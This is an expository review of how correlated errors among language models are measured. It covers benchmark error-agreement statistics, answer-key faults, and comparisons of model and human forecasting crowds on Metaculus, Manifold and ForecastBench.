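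Phi accounts for the models' accuracy, but it treats any two wrong answers as the same, so match 10 counts as a shared failure even though the models picked different results. It also cannot reach 1 when two models differ in accuracy. If one is right 90% of the time and the other 60%, phi is at most 0.41, even when the weaker model misses every question that the stronger one misses.

Researchers usually compare how often two models agree when both are wrong with how often they would agree if they chose at random among the wrong options. Kim and colleagues used a baseline of one third for a test with four options per question, and 12.7% for another test in which most questions had ten.

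But wrong options are seldom equally attractive. Suppose each four-option question has one tempting wrong option that draws 75.5% of all wrong answers, while the other two draw 12.25% each. When two models that choose independently are both wrong, they will give the same answer with probability 0.755² + 2 × 0.1225², or 60%. Kim and colleagues found the same average rate on their four-option test. Wrong answers therefore clustered on that test, but the 60% figure can't establish whether this happened because the models resemble one another or because the questions had tempting wrong options.

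A model's wrong answers can concentrate on one option. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, Bradley (2024) asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, nine multiple-choice reading questions 1,200 times each, without the passages and with the options shuffled. On three of the nine, the model chose the same wrong option more than 99% of the time. It sometimes chose the same answer even when shown only the options, without the question.

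If a decoy fools most of the panel, the vote will fail, whatever caused the errors to cluster. But the cause is important to the claim that models have become too alike, because people might fall for the same decoy.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, use other models' wrong answers to set the baseline, instead of assuming that models choose among wrong answers at random. They take the cases in which at least one of two models is wrong and measure the share in which both give the same wrong answer. In the football table, this is two out of five, or 40%. To get the baseline, they start with the share of these cases in which both models would be wrong if they erred independently, here 0.16/0.64 = 25%. They multiply that share by how often the remaining models' wrong answers coincide on the same questions.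 If those answers coincided 80% of the time, the baseline would be 20%, compared with 12.5% under random choice between the two wrong results.

This baseline allows for decoys, but it estimates the chance that both models are wrong from their overall error rates, so questions that are hard for all models still produce an apparent excess. A false belief that all the models picked up from the same web pages would also raise the baseline, just as a decoy does. The adjusted figure therefore leaves out part of what all the models have in common, which is what people worried about monoculture would most like to measure.

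CAPA has weaknesses too. Tieman and Markou note that it assumes all wrong options are equally attractive, and that it counts agreement on right answers as well as wrong ones. It also adjusts for a model's average accuracy but not for differences between questions. The misled crowd of the previous section has a CAPA of 0.57 on two-way choices, even though its members vote independently on each question.

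Because CAPA uses the probabilities that models assign to answers, it rises with their confidence. Suppose the correct answers to a set of yes-or-no questions are evenly split, and a model always puts 60% on yes. Its CAPA with an exact copy of itself is 0.04. If it always put 100% on yes, its CAPA would be 1. Models could therefore look more similar as they become more confident, even if none of their picks changed. Goel and colleagues also ran a version that uses only the picks, and similarity still rose with capability, so confidence alone doesn't explain the trend they report.

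### Mistaken answer keys

All of these measures except overall agreement depend on an answer key. If the key is wrong on a question and both models answer correctly, their matching answers are counted as an identical shared error. This distortion is worst for the most accurate models, because they make few real errors and so mistakes in the key account for a larger share of the errors counted against them.

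The table below shows this for two independent models on a four-option test. When they are wrong, they pick each wrong option equally often. The faulty key marks a randomly chosen wrong option as correct on 3% of the questions.

| True accuracy of each model | Answer key | Agreement when both are marked wrong | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | correct | 33% | 0 |
| 60% | 3% faulty | 36% | 0.03 |
| 95% | correct | 33% | 0 |
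| 95% | 3% faulty | 89% | 0.35 |

The two strong models have nothing in common except that they are usually right, yet they appear to make the same mistake 89% of the time. A few faulty labels can therefore make it look as though errors become more alike as models improve, a trend that both Kim and colleagues and Goel and colleagues report. Goel and colleagues chose tests on which the leading models still scored well below 100%, which should have kept this effect small. On an older test where current models score close to 100%, the effect could account for much of the measured correlation.

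Bradley found such labels by looking at the questions on which models agreed most. He examined the answers of 37 models to more than 12,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the multiple-choice test MMLU. On seven questions, at least 36 of the models chose the same "wrong" option. For six of the seven, the answer key was mistaken or more than one option was correct. Seven questions are very few, and Bradley believes that most labels on the test are sound. Still, when nearly all models choose the same "wrong" answer, researchers should suspect the key before the models.

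Checking only the questions where models agree on an answer the key marks wrong would introduce a new bias. It would find faulty labels that make models look alike but miss those that make them look different, such as a wrong label that one model happens to match. A fair check also needs a random sample of the remaining questions, and reviewers who don't know what the models answered. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), a study of rough numerical estimates, a check of the answer key flagged 5.5% of items as possible errors. Removing them changed the models' mean error per item by 5.3%, so faulty labels were not the main source of error there.

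The answer key should also be independent of the models under test. Kohli used an older collection of preference questions because some labels in the newer version come from the joint verdict of two language models. Scoring similar models against those labels would be circular.

Using the majority human answer as the label creates a different problem when people disagree. In Kohli's main tests, models judge whether one sentence follows from another, and the label is the most common reply among 100 people. If those people split almost evenly, a model that sides with the minority has hardly made an error in the ordinary sense. Kohli therefore also looked at the 179 questions on which at least 80% of people agreed. On these, the nine models still counted as only 2.67 effective votes, equivalent to a mean correlation of about 0.30, compared with 0.39 on the full set. Ambiguous labels may explain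 some of the correlation, but probably not most of it.

### The outcome inside every forecast error

The correlation of signed errors is the easiest of these measures to misread. Consider two forecasters whose forecasts f₁ and f₂ are unrelated to each other and to what happens. Let y be the outcome, 0 or 1. The covariance of their errors is

$$\operatorname{Cov}(f_1-y,\;f_2-y)=\operatorname{Cov}(f_1,f_2)-\operatorname{Cov}(f_1,y)-\operatorname{Cov}(f_2,y)+\operatorname{Var}(y)$$

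The first three terms are zero by assumption, but Var(y) remains because both errors contain the same outcome. If half the events happen, Var(y) is 0.25. If each set of forecasts has a standard deviation of 0.2, each error has a variance of 0.2² + 0.25 = 0.29. The correlation is therefore

$$r=\frac{0.25}{0.25+0.04}\approx 0.86$$

Two people who chose their forecasts at random, independently of each other, would get this result, because both forecasts are too low when an event happens and too high when it doesn't. The correlation between their errors is even higher when the forecasts vary less, reaching 0.96 when the forecasts' standard deviation is 0.1.

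Skill reduces the effect without removing it. Suppose two forecasters give an average of 65% to events that happen and 35% to events that don't, and their forecasts vary independently around those averages with a standard deviation of 0.2. Each forecaster's Brier score is 0.35² + 0.2² = 0.1625, and the correlation of their errors is 0.1225/0.1625, or 0.75. Spiro's three models had Brier scores between 0.16 and 0.18 and a mean error correlation of 0.77. The comparison is rough because the example assumes evenly split outcomes and no lean towards yes, whereas Spiro's models did lean towards yes. But it is close enough to undermine his conclusion that the three models amount to a single oracle with some noise added, since models that share nothing beyond the outcome could produce about the same correlation.

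The raw correlation is useful for predicting how little averaging would help. For the forecasts drawn from hats, the correlation is 0.86, and averaging any number of them would leave the 0.25 unchanged. But the correlation is not evidence that the forecasters think alike.

A better test shuffles one model's forecasts among events with the same outcome and recalculates the correlation. Shuffling preserves each model's skill but removes any other link between their forecasts. In the football table, the average correlation after shuffling is 0.87, so most of the original 0.95 comes from the shared outcome. Another test correlates the forecasts separately for matches that ended in a home win and those that didn't. Pooling the two groups gives a correlation of 0.64, which is still substantial. The remaining correlation may come from similarities between the models or from surprising results, since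 any sensible forecaster will be wrong about a strong home side that loses.

The same problem affects any error measured against a noisy reference. Kim and colleagues had models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, subtracted a human rating from each model's, and correlated these differences for each pair of models. This correlation would be 0.5 even if the two models' ratings and the human's were all unrelated, provided they were equally spread out. They caution that such ratings are subjective. Any quirk of the human rater will appear as an error that all the models share.

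### Allowing for difficulty

Voters' errors can be correlated because they find the same questions hard, as in the misled crowd. Whether to adjust for this depends on the purpose. The unadjusted figure is better for predicting how a panel will perform, because shared difficulty harms a vote as much as any other source of correlation. Finding out whether models share weaknesses that other competent voters would not requires an adjusted figure.

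Kohli adjusts for difficulty with a shuffling test. He sorted the questions into three bands by how much the 100 people disagreed, then shuffled each model's record of right and wrong answers within each band. This keeps every model's error rate in every band but breaks any other connection between models. Over 10,000 shuffles the mean correlation was 0.060, and no shuffle came near the observed 0.391. Kohli concludes that shared difficulty alone cannot explain the correlation.

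That conclusion is too strong, because the test rules out only difficulty as measured by human disagreement, in three broad bands. Suppose the quarter of items that are hard for the misled crowd are questions that people find easy. The bands would then fail to separate hard items from easy ones, and shuffling would bring the correlation of 0.57 down to about zero, even though shared difficulty is its only cause. The number of bands also matters. On Kohli's main test, difficulty explained 6.8% of the shortfall in the panel's accuracy with three bands and 13.5% with ten.

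Asking the models to rate each question's difficulty does not help much. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), models rated almost every item as easy, and one put all 250 in the two lowest difficulty levels. Adjusting for these ratings removed between 0% and 35% of the excess variance in the models' repeated judgments.

Difficulty can instead be measured by how many models get a question wrong. Using this measure, Goel and colleagues found that similarity was much the same at every level of difficulty, with a slight rise for the hardest questions. But a question that many models miss because of a shared false belief also counts as hard, so adjusting for difficulty can remove the shared error that researchers are trying to measure. *Same Answer, Different Reasons* (2026), a study of models working in several languages, acknowledges that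 its own adjustment "removes part of the very correctness signal under test" and treats the adjusted result as a lower bound.

Repeated answers let researchers separate the two kinds of dependence. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, estimates from one model were almost independent once the question and the run were fixed, with correlations between −0.010 and +0.032. With only the question fixed, the correlation reached 0.65 for one model, because some runs had used different versions of the prompt. As in the misled crowd, errors were still correlated across questions, with correlations between 0.37 and 0.60 for single estimates from two different models, depending on the analysis.

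### Comparing models with people

Comparing the models with people could show how much correlation the questions themselves produce. If people who take the same test have equally correlated errors, the models' correlation doesn't indicate a problem specific to models. Kohli estimated that ten people were worth 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes across his three sentence tests, while the nine models were worth 2.2 to 2.5. These figures correspond to mean correlations of roughly 0.08 to 0.17 for people and 0.33 to 0.39 for models.

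The gap is large, but the comparison is biased in people's favour. Kohli built his human panels by drawing ten replies per question from the same 100 people whose most common reply served as the answer key. The most popular human answer is therefore correct by definition, so the data cannot include questions on which people are collectively misled, where their errors would be most correlated. Careless replies also lower the correlation between people's errors, because one person's slip is unrelated to another's.

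Forecasting avoids the first of these problems, since neither people nor models decide what happens. Spiro compares his figure of 0.77 with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but he takes that range from earlier work rather than calculating it on the same 568 questions. As the forecasts drawn from hats show, the correlation depends heavily on how varied the forecasts are and how evenly the outcomes split. A fair comparison would need individual people's forecasts on the same events, made with the same information and scored in the same way.

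## Forecasting: crowds of models scored against real events

### Twelve models and 925 people

Between October 2023 and January 2024, twelve language models and a crowd of people forecast the same 31 events before anyone knew the outcomes. Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (2024), in *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, took the questions from a tournament on Metaculus, a website where people post probabilities for future events and earn points for accuracy. The questions were all yes-or-no and ranged from interest rates to air quality in India. Within 48 hours of a question opening, the researchers gave it to each model three times, along with the tournament's background text. They used the median of all the replies as the model crowd's forecast, and the median on the site at about the same time as the human forecast. During the tournament, 925 people made at least one forecast.

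The model crowd's mean Brier score was 0.20 and the human crowd's was 0.19. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.85), meaning that two equally accurate crowds would often differ by at least this much.

This is weak evidence that the crowds were equally accurate. Scores varied a great deal from question to question. Going by the paper's means and standard deviations, the results fit anything from a model crowd that is better by about 0.07 to one that is worse by about 0.09. The human crowd itself was only 0.06 better than a forecaster who always says 50%, and on these 31 questions that forecaster would also have been "not statistically different" from the human crowd. The paper adds a test that rules out differences above 0.081, and it concedes that this bound is quite wide. To detect a difference of 0.02 reliably with the paper's method, one would need about a thousand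 questions. (Comparing the crowds question by question would probably take fewer, but the paper's test treats the two sets of scores as unrelated samples.)

The model crowd beat the 50% baseline of 0.25. But three of its members, GPT-4 (0.15), GPT-4 with web search (0.16) and Google's Bard (0.19), scored better than the crowd, though the differences were too small to be significant on so few questions. Still, GPT-4 would have been an obvious pick in 2023, and following it alone would have worked better than polling all twelve models. The twelve were also less varied than they might appear, since they included GPT-4 twice, with and without web search, and Google's PaLM 2 twice, through two different services.

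The models leaned towards yes. Their mean forecast was 57%, but only 14 of the 31 events (45%) happened. Averaging can't remove a lean that most of the models share, and forecasts that are 12 points too high on average add 0.12², or about 0.015, to the Brier score. The paper compares the lean to acquiescence, the tendency of survey respondents to agree with a statement whatever its content. The lean may extend beyond the models of 2023. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, reports that leading models' probabilities on prediction-market questions exceed the observed frequencies.

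In a second study, Schoenegger and colleagues showed GPT-4 and Claude 2 the human median and asked them to reconsider. GPT-4's score improved from 0.17 to 0.14 and Claude 2's from 0.22 to 0.15. Averaging each model's forecast with the human median instead did slightly better, at 0.13 for GPT-4 and 0.14 for Claude 2. The differences between the two methods are small, and the statistical test counted three answers to the same question as separate evidence. But nothing in these results suggests that the models could tell when the human median deserved more than half the weight.

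### What models already know about the past

Schoenegger and colleagues ruled out leaked answers by waiting for events to happen. This is slow, so many researchers instead test models on questions whose outcomes are already public. Xu and colleagues distinguish two ways an outcome can leak into such a test. It may be in the model's training data, which this report calls contamination, or in material the model retrieves while answering, such as a news article with the wrong date.

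In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) measured how much contamination can distort a comparison. He put 254 questions to five small models that he ran locally and ten larger commercial ones, including GPT-5.4, Gemini Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The questions came from Manifold, a site where traders bet play money on future events, and the models answered without searching the web. Of these questions, 94 ended after 1 September 2025, by which time the training data of all fifteen models had stopped.

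On the main set of 208 questions, most of them older, the small models' mean forecast had a Brier score of 0.345 and the large models' had a score of 0.254, a gap of 35.8%. On the 94 clean questions, the scores were 0.340 and 0.312, and the gap fell to 8.9%.

Nearly all of this change came from the large models doing worse. The small models' score hardly changed, and four of the five had training data that stopped before any of the questions ended, so they could not have learned any outcomes from it. This suggests that the clean questions were no harder than the others. The most likely explanation is that the large models had seen in training how some of the older questions turned out. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, picked the right side on 70% of the questions that ended before its training cutoff and on 44% of those that ended later.

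Douven infers that much of the large models' apparent advantage comes from knowledge of outcomes rather than better reasoning. His evidence for contamination is strong, but the clean questions are a poor test of whether the large models reason better. All fifteen models scored worse on them than a forecaster who always says 50%, so the scores can't show whether the large ones would regain their lead with access to news.

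### Diversity or caution

| Forecast on the 94 clean questions | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Median of the fifteen models | 0.343 |
| Mean of the fifteen models | 0.313 |
| Neural network trained on older questions | 0.264 |
| Always 50% | 0.250 |
| Two-model formula | 0.243 |
| Learned weights (logistic regression) | 0.241 |

The plain mean did badly because the forecasts contained almost no information about what would happen. In random pairs of one event that happened and one that didn't, the mean gave the higher probability to the event that happened only 49.8% of the time. When forecasts are unrelated to outcomes and half the events happen, the expected Brier score is 0.25 plus the average squared distance of the forecasts from 50%. Uninformative forecasts would therefore score 0.313 if they were typically 25 points from 50%. Condorcet's competence condition failed here, so the average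 would not have been good even if the models had been independent.

Douven then trained two methods on the 160 older questions and tested them on the 94 clean ones. Logistic regression, which learns a weight for each model, reached 0.241, and a small neural network reached 0.264. He argues that these methods succeed by exploiting diversity, meaning errors only weakly correlated across models. Nine of the regression's fifteen weights were negative, so a high forecast from one of those models lowered the combined forecast. Models whose errors were less correlated with the others' tended to get larger weights (a rank correlation of 0.48), while accuracy was barely correlated with weight (−0.08). But with only fifteen models, a rank correlation of 0.48 is not significant at the usual 5% level.

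His most striking evidence is a formula that a search program found when it looked for a simple approximation to the neural network. It uses two models only:

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(p_{\text{Gemini Pro}}-p_{\text{Claude Haiku}})}}$$

If Gemini Pro's forecast is 90% and Claude Haiku 4.5's is 40%, the formula gives 62%. The formula scored 0.243 on the clean questions, doing almost as well as the weights learned from all fifteen models did. Douven takes this as a strong sign that the benefit comes from a few complementary patterns of error.

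A simpler explanation for most of the gain is that the formula keeps forecasts close to 50%, which improves the score when forecasts are uninformative. The difference between two probabilities always lies between −1 and 1, so the formula can only give forecasts between about 27% and 73%. It improved on the plain mean by 0.070, but forecasting 50% every time, without using any of the fifteen models, would have improved on it by 0.063. Moving each of the mean's forecasts halfway to 50% would have lowered its score to about 0.266, roughly the neural network's level.

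The learned weights' results on individual questions also fit this explanation. They beat the plain mean on only 46 of the 94 questions, yet had a much better average score. Saying 50% instead of 80% improves a forecaster's score by 0.39 if the event doesn't happen and worsens it by only 0.21 if it does. A cautious forecaster can therefore do worse on half the questions and still have a much better average.

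Caution can't explain everything, because it doesn't change which events get the higher probabilities. The learned weights gave an event that happened a higher probability than one that didn't 63% of the time, and the neural network did so 66% of the time. With 94 questions, the margin of error is about 11 points either way, so there is probably some real signal in how the models disagree. The neural network also beat the mean on 62 of the 94 questions, more than one would expect from caution alone. The formula's score is not a clean test, because the search that produced it used questions from the main set, including 48 of the 94 on which Douven then scored it.

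A better test of the diversity explanation would compare the learned weights with a plain mean that is moved towards 50% by an amount fitted to the same older questions. If the learned weights still did better, their advantage would have to come from the weighting rather than from forecasts closer to 50%.

### Traders as the benchmark

Douven also compared the models with Manifold's traders. A market's closing price reflects news up to the end of the question, so he compared each model with the price on its training cutoff date. Every model still did worse than the market, with Brier scores 1.6 to 2.6 times as high. The mean forecast of all fifteen models scored 0.266 on the main set, twice the 0.132 of market prices in August 2025, the latest cutoff among the models.

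The matching is less fair than it sounds, because about three quarters of the 208 questions had already ended by August 2025, and for those the "matched" price was just the closing price. Models whose training data stopped in September 2024 allow a better comparison, since only 27 questions had ended by then. One of these models, GPT-5.4, scored 0.347 against the market's 0.204. The traders still win easily, but their score at that date was not much better than that of a constant 50% forecast.

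Douven attributes the difference from Schoenegger's results to the human opponents. Traders who bet repeatedly and react to one another are harder to beat than tournament volunteers who forecast only once. The information given to the models probably matters at least as much. GPT-4 scored 0.15 in 2023, while none of Douven's fifteen models did better than 0.264 on the clean questions, even though several were far more capable than GPT-4. Schoenegger and colleagues supplied detailed background on each question soon after it opened, whereas Douven supplied only one sentence and a date, and some of his models had to forecast events more than two years after their training data ended.

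### Choosing models that differ

*Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) compared taking five forecasts per question from the best model with spreading the five over several models. It used 113 yes-or-no questions from a 2025 Metaculus tournament for AI systems. All four researchers work for Mantic, a forecasting company. They used Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4, Kimi K2.5 and a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that they had trained further on other forecasting questions. Each model forecast from news and other evidence that the researchers had gathered beforehand. The scoring rule is logarithmic, with 0 points for a forecast of 50% and 100 for certainty in the right outcome.

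The researchers scored all 101 teams of five samples that their rules allowed. The best team had two samples from the further-trained model and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Without Grok 4, the best team scored about 1.7 points lower, even though Grok 4 ranked only third on its own. Excluding the further-trained model lowered the best score by about 0.6 points, and excluding either GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1. Aitchison and colleagues use the ambiguity decomposition to explain Grok 4's larger effect. They say its forecasts differed more from the others', so it added more spread for a given level of accuracy.

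That may well be right, but the experiment can't establish it. The researchers chose the best team on the same 113 questions used to score it, and they give no confidence intervals. They regard the ranking of the models' contributions as robust and the exact sizes as only indicative, but the ranking looks fragile too. A gap of 1.7 points per question adds up to 192 points over the whole test. Two surprising events could produce it if a team with Grok 4 gave each a 20% chance and the team without it gave each 10%.

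The paper allowed at most three samples from any model in a team of five, so its finding that the best team never takes all its samples from one model was guaranteed. Its experiments that mixed models in continuous proportions are more informative. Mixing GPT-5 with Gemini 3 Pro gained at most 0.6 points over the better of the two, while mixing in the further-trained model gained about 2.7.

Leaked information may be a problem here as well. The researchers meant to collect only what a forecaster could have known at the time, but the cutoff they report for sources is the date on which each question resolved, and an article from the day before may nearly reveal the answer. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of eleven analyses, describes another backtest in which a system scored 0.108 against 0.111 for the median of leading human forecasters. The system's developers found leaks in 1.65% of its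 search results. If leaks occurred independently and each forecast drew on twenty results, 28% of the forecasts would have had at least one.

### Are three models one oracle?

Spiro, by contrast, comes close to saying that consulting several models is barely better than consulting one. In the first of his three studies, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro forecast 568 Metaculus questions that had ended between 2019 and 2025. The mean correlation between their errors was 0.77, but measuring the forecasts against the same outcome could by itself produce a correlation about that high, so the figure doesn't prove that the models reason in similar ways.

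The correlations, together with the models' Brier scores and mean errors, are enough to calculate the exact score of the three models' average forecast, which is 0.150. Individually, Claude scored 0.161, Gemini 0.182 and GPT-4o 0.183. So although the three supposedly act as a single oracle, their plain average would have beaten the best of them, and by more than the 0.01 that separated the two crowds in Schoenegger's study. It would still have been far behind the Metaculus community, which scored 0.084.

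These figures are less reliable because all three models answered in 2025, long after many of the events, and may have seen the outcomes in training. Spiro flagged 154 questions as probably leaked because all three models were more than 95% sure of the right answer. Without those questions, the models' scores rose to between 0.21 and 0.25, and the mean correlation barely changed, at 0.78. But this filter removes easy questions that the models could have answered without a leak, and it keeps questions whose outcome only one or two of the models had seen. Such partial leaks would make averaging look more useful than it is for genuine forecasts. Douven's rule, which filters questions by date, avoids both problems.

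The other finding that holds despite the artefact is that all three models' forecasts were too high on average, by 7, 12 and 14 points. This is only weak evidence of a bias towards yes, because if fewer than half the events happened, someone who always says 50% would also be too high on average. But cautiously staying close to 50% can't explain the result for Schoenegger's models, because their mean forecast was above 50% when fewer than half the events happened.

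### How machines compare with people in 2026

The forecasting systems of 2026 are better than the results of 2023 would suggest. Most of the leading ones search for news, and several combine models from different companies. They also compete on live questions, so contamination is much less of a concern. The debate now is whether they have caught up with the best human forecasters.

ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. An earlier update from the institute, *How well can large language models predict the future?*, reported a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.101 for GPT-4.5, then the best model, and 0.081 for superforecasters. It projected parity for late 2026. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*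 reported that several systems were "statistically indistinguishable" from superforecasters. The leading system, from Cassi AI, searches for evidence, collects forecasts from an ensemble of models and has another model weigh their reasoning.

The phrase deserves the same suspicion as in 2024. A test of whether Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate gave a p-value of 0.41, which is little reason to think the system was worse. For the entries from xAI and Google DeepMind, the p-values were between 0.14 and 0.16, which is mild evidence that the superforecasters were still ahead.

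The human side of the comparison has a larger weakness. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has since relied on statistical extrapolation, which it says grows less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* argues that every claim of parity therefore compares the models with a 2024 snapshot of human forecasting. Good Judgment has an interest in the outcome because it sells superforecasters' services, but the institute concedes the point and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

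Some of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets, and entrants see the current market price. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) found that 442 of the 527 forecasters tested by August had scored worse than the price they were given, and that none had reliably beaten it after correction for the number of comparisons. Cassi's system and the superforecaster median came closest. An entrant that repeated the price would therefore do better than most of the field, so a high score on these questions is weak evidence of a system's own ability to forecast.

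A commenter on the institute's earlier update raised a different objection, that it is unfair to compare a single model with the median of a crowd of superforecasters, because a crowd usually beats its typical member. Metaculus avoids this problem by comparing teams. Its tournaments for AI systems, now called FutureEval, compare ten professional forecasters, known as Pros, with the ten best bots, using the median of each team's forecasts on yes-or-no questions. Metaculus chooses the bots by their results on questions the Pros don't answer, so luck on the shared questions can't influence the selection. The bots can't see the Pros' forecasts. In the table, a score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the Pros did better.

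| Season | Bot team's average score against the Pros |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI systems would overtake its Pros in mid-2027. The gap nearly closed in the spring season, according to Wilson's (2026) analysis for the site, *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*. Metaculus gives the spring score, over 99 questions, a 95% confidence interval of −4.87 to 2.37. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the Pros won by even less in the summer (p = 0.935). Like Schoenegger's results, these can't prove equality. But the spring interval rules out a deficit like the 20 points of a year earlier, which makes the spring result far more informative than the one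 from 2023.

In the spring, nine of the ten Pros placed above every bot, yet the median forecast of ten bots almost matched that of ten Pros. This suggests that combining forecasts helped the bots more than the Pros. The reason may be that each bot runs its own searches and makes its own errors, which the median discards. If so, bots with different sources of information are less alike than Spiro's three models, which all answered the same short prompt without searching.

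Adding more bots to a team soon stopped helping. In the spring the best single bot scored −4.51 against the Pros, teams of two to ten scored around −2, and larger teams did worse as weaker bots joined. In the summer a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. The median can absorb a few bad forecasts but not many, so the competence condition still matters. Differences among small teams were too noisy for Metaculus to identify a best size.

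At least one entrant has built on the idea behind Aitchison's experiment. The highest-placed open-source bot in the spring takes the median of several leading models' forecasts, and includes Grok because its forecasts correlate weakly with the others'. The bot came a respectable eleventh of 173, but that ranking doesn't show how much Grok contributed.

People and machines also compete in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest of about fifty questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that in the spring of 2026 humans took the first two places and a system from the company Preseen came third. In the summer an AI won for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, had written a year earlier that language models couldn't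 compete with the best human forecasters, but in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) he says he now thinks they are close. Placings in the Cup are much weaker evidence than the team scores, because with hundreds of entrants and so few questions, the winner has probably been lucky as well as skilled.

The questions in all these contests are about whether something will happen, but a government choosing a policy would rather know what will happen if it adopts one. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (November 2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested such conditional questions about a year earlier and that the models did significantly worse on them. Their near-parity on ordinary questions may therefore not extend to conditional ones.

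### Letting the models confer

Some of the best systems have their models debate before settling on a forecast. *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025) tested a minimal version, in which three models made forecasts, saw one another's once and then revised their own. In groups of different models, this lowered the log loss by 0.020 to 0.022, or about 4%. Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, so the gain is like raising that probability from 60% to a little over 61%. Groups of three copies of the same model did not improve.

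This pattern could mean that different models learn from each other, but it could also come from averaging alone. A model that sees two other forecasts can move towards the middle. Moving every member to the group's mean always improves the members' average score if they disagreed, and copies of one model seldom disagree much, so they have little to gain. Xu and colleagues note that the study doesn't directly measure how distinct the models' errors were.

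To show that discussion itself helps, an experiment has to compare the revised forecasts with a plain average of the original ones. It also helps to include groups whose members see each other's answers but don't talk, as *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026) does in its first study. Schoenegger's second study made the first comparison using a human crowd's forecast, and the plain average was more accurate.

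Discussion is more likely to help when each model knows something the others don't, but the findings are mixed. Xu and colleagues describe work in which giving each model its own share of the evidence prevented herding and led to more substantial revisions. In *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, however, discussion produced a significant gain only when all the models had the same information. The paper suggests that the extra information may have been of little use for forecasting, so sharing it could not improve the forecasts much.

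## Benchmark audits: how often different models make the same mistake

When two models both get a multiple-choice question wrong, researchers can check whether they chose the same wrong option. Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available models, ranks more than two thousand of them on a public leaderboard and publishes their answers to each test question, so researchers can do this without running any models themselves.

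### Two leaderboards

Kim and colleagues analysed 349 models from that leaderboard, as well as models from Helm, a Stanford leaderboard that includes many commercial models. For each pair, they measured how often the two models gave the same answer when both were wrong.

| | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Options per question | mostly 10 | 4 |
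| Same wrong answer when both are wrong | 42% | 60% |
| Expected if models chose at random among wrong options | 13% | 33% |
| Pairs that agreed more often than that | 100% | 97.5% |

Random choice is a low bar, since some wrong options tempt almost everyone. Still, the observed rates are far above it.

Kim and colleagues used regression to estimate how much each trait of a pair of models affects their agreement, holding the other traits constant. On the Hugging Face data, coming from the same company adds 6.6 percentage points, and having the same base architecture (the design of the network inside the model) adds 7.6. Agreement falls by 2.2 points for each standard deviation of difference in size. On Helm, a shared company adds only 2.2 points. The Helm regression leaves out architecture and size because makers of commercial models often keep them secret.

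These effects are small compared with the agreement that remains without them. For two Hugging Face models of average accuracy, from different companies and with different architectures, the regression predicts the same wrong answer on 40% of the questions both get wrong. That is 27 percentage points above chance, so using models from different companies removes only a small part of the overlap.

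The regression also includes each model's accuracy and the product of the two accuracies. The table shows what its coefficients imply for pairs of models from different companies and, on Hugging Face, with different architectures.

| Accuracy of the two models | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Both one standard deviation above average | 45% | 74% |
| One above, one below | 38% | 58% |
| Both one standard deviation below average | 39% | 52% |

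Kim and colleagues conclude that more accurate models make more similar errors. The Helm results strongly support this, with a gap of 22 points between pairs of strong models and pairs of weak ones. On Hugging Face the gap is only about 5 points, and whether the two models are similarly accurate matters almost as much as how accurate they are. The gap may be smaller there partly because the researchers started from the 500 most accurate models, so even a model one standard deviation below average is fairly good.

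The paper's standard errors are probably too small. The Hugging Face regression treats 60,726 pairs as independent observations, but they come from only 349 models, and one unusual model affects all 348 of its pairs. Tieman and Markou estimate that traits of the individual models account for 61% to 85% of the variation among pairs in their own data. The 7-point effects on Hugging Face would probably remain statistically significant in a stricter analysis, but the 2.2-point effect of a shared company on HELM might not.

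### The same model twice?

Google's text-unicorn and palmyra-x-v3, from a company called Writer, stand out on Helm. They were both wrong on about 22% of the questions, or roughly 3,100, and gave the same wrong answer on all but about four of these (99.87%). Two Meta models, one of which seems to be built on a close relative of the other, matched on 97%.

Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated relationship between the Google and Writer models. Similar training text can't plausibly produce agreement this close, so the two models are probably directly connected. The answers alone can't show whether one model derives from the other or both derive from a third. Including both on a panel as representatives of two companies would in effect count one vote twice.

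### Questions that every model missed

Bradley did a similar study before Kim's, in 2024. It compared the answers of 37 models on MMLU-Pro and found 160 questions that all of them got wrong.

Ignorance alone can't explain why all 37 models missed the same 160 questions. Each question had ten options, so 37 models guessing at random would all miss a given question only 2% of the time. Guessing would produce 160 such failures only if every model guessed on nearly 8,000 questions. Tempting wrong options or mistakes in the answer key must have led the models away from the answers marked correct.

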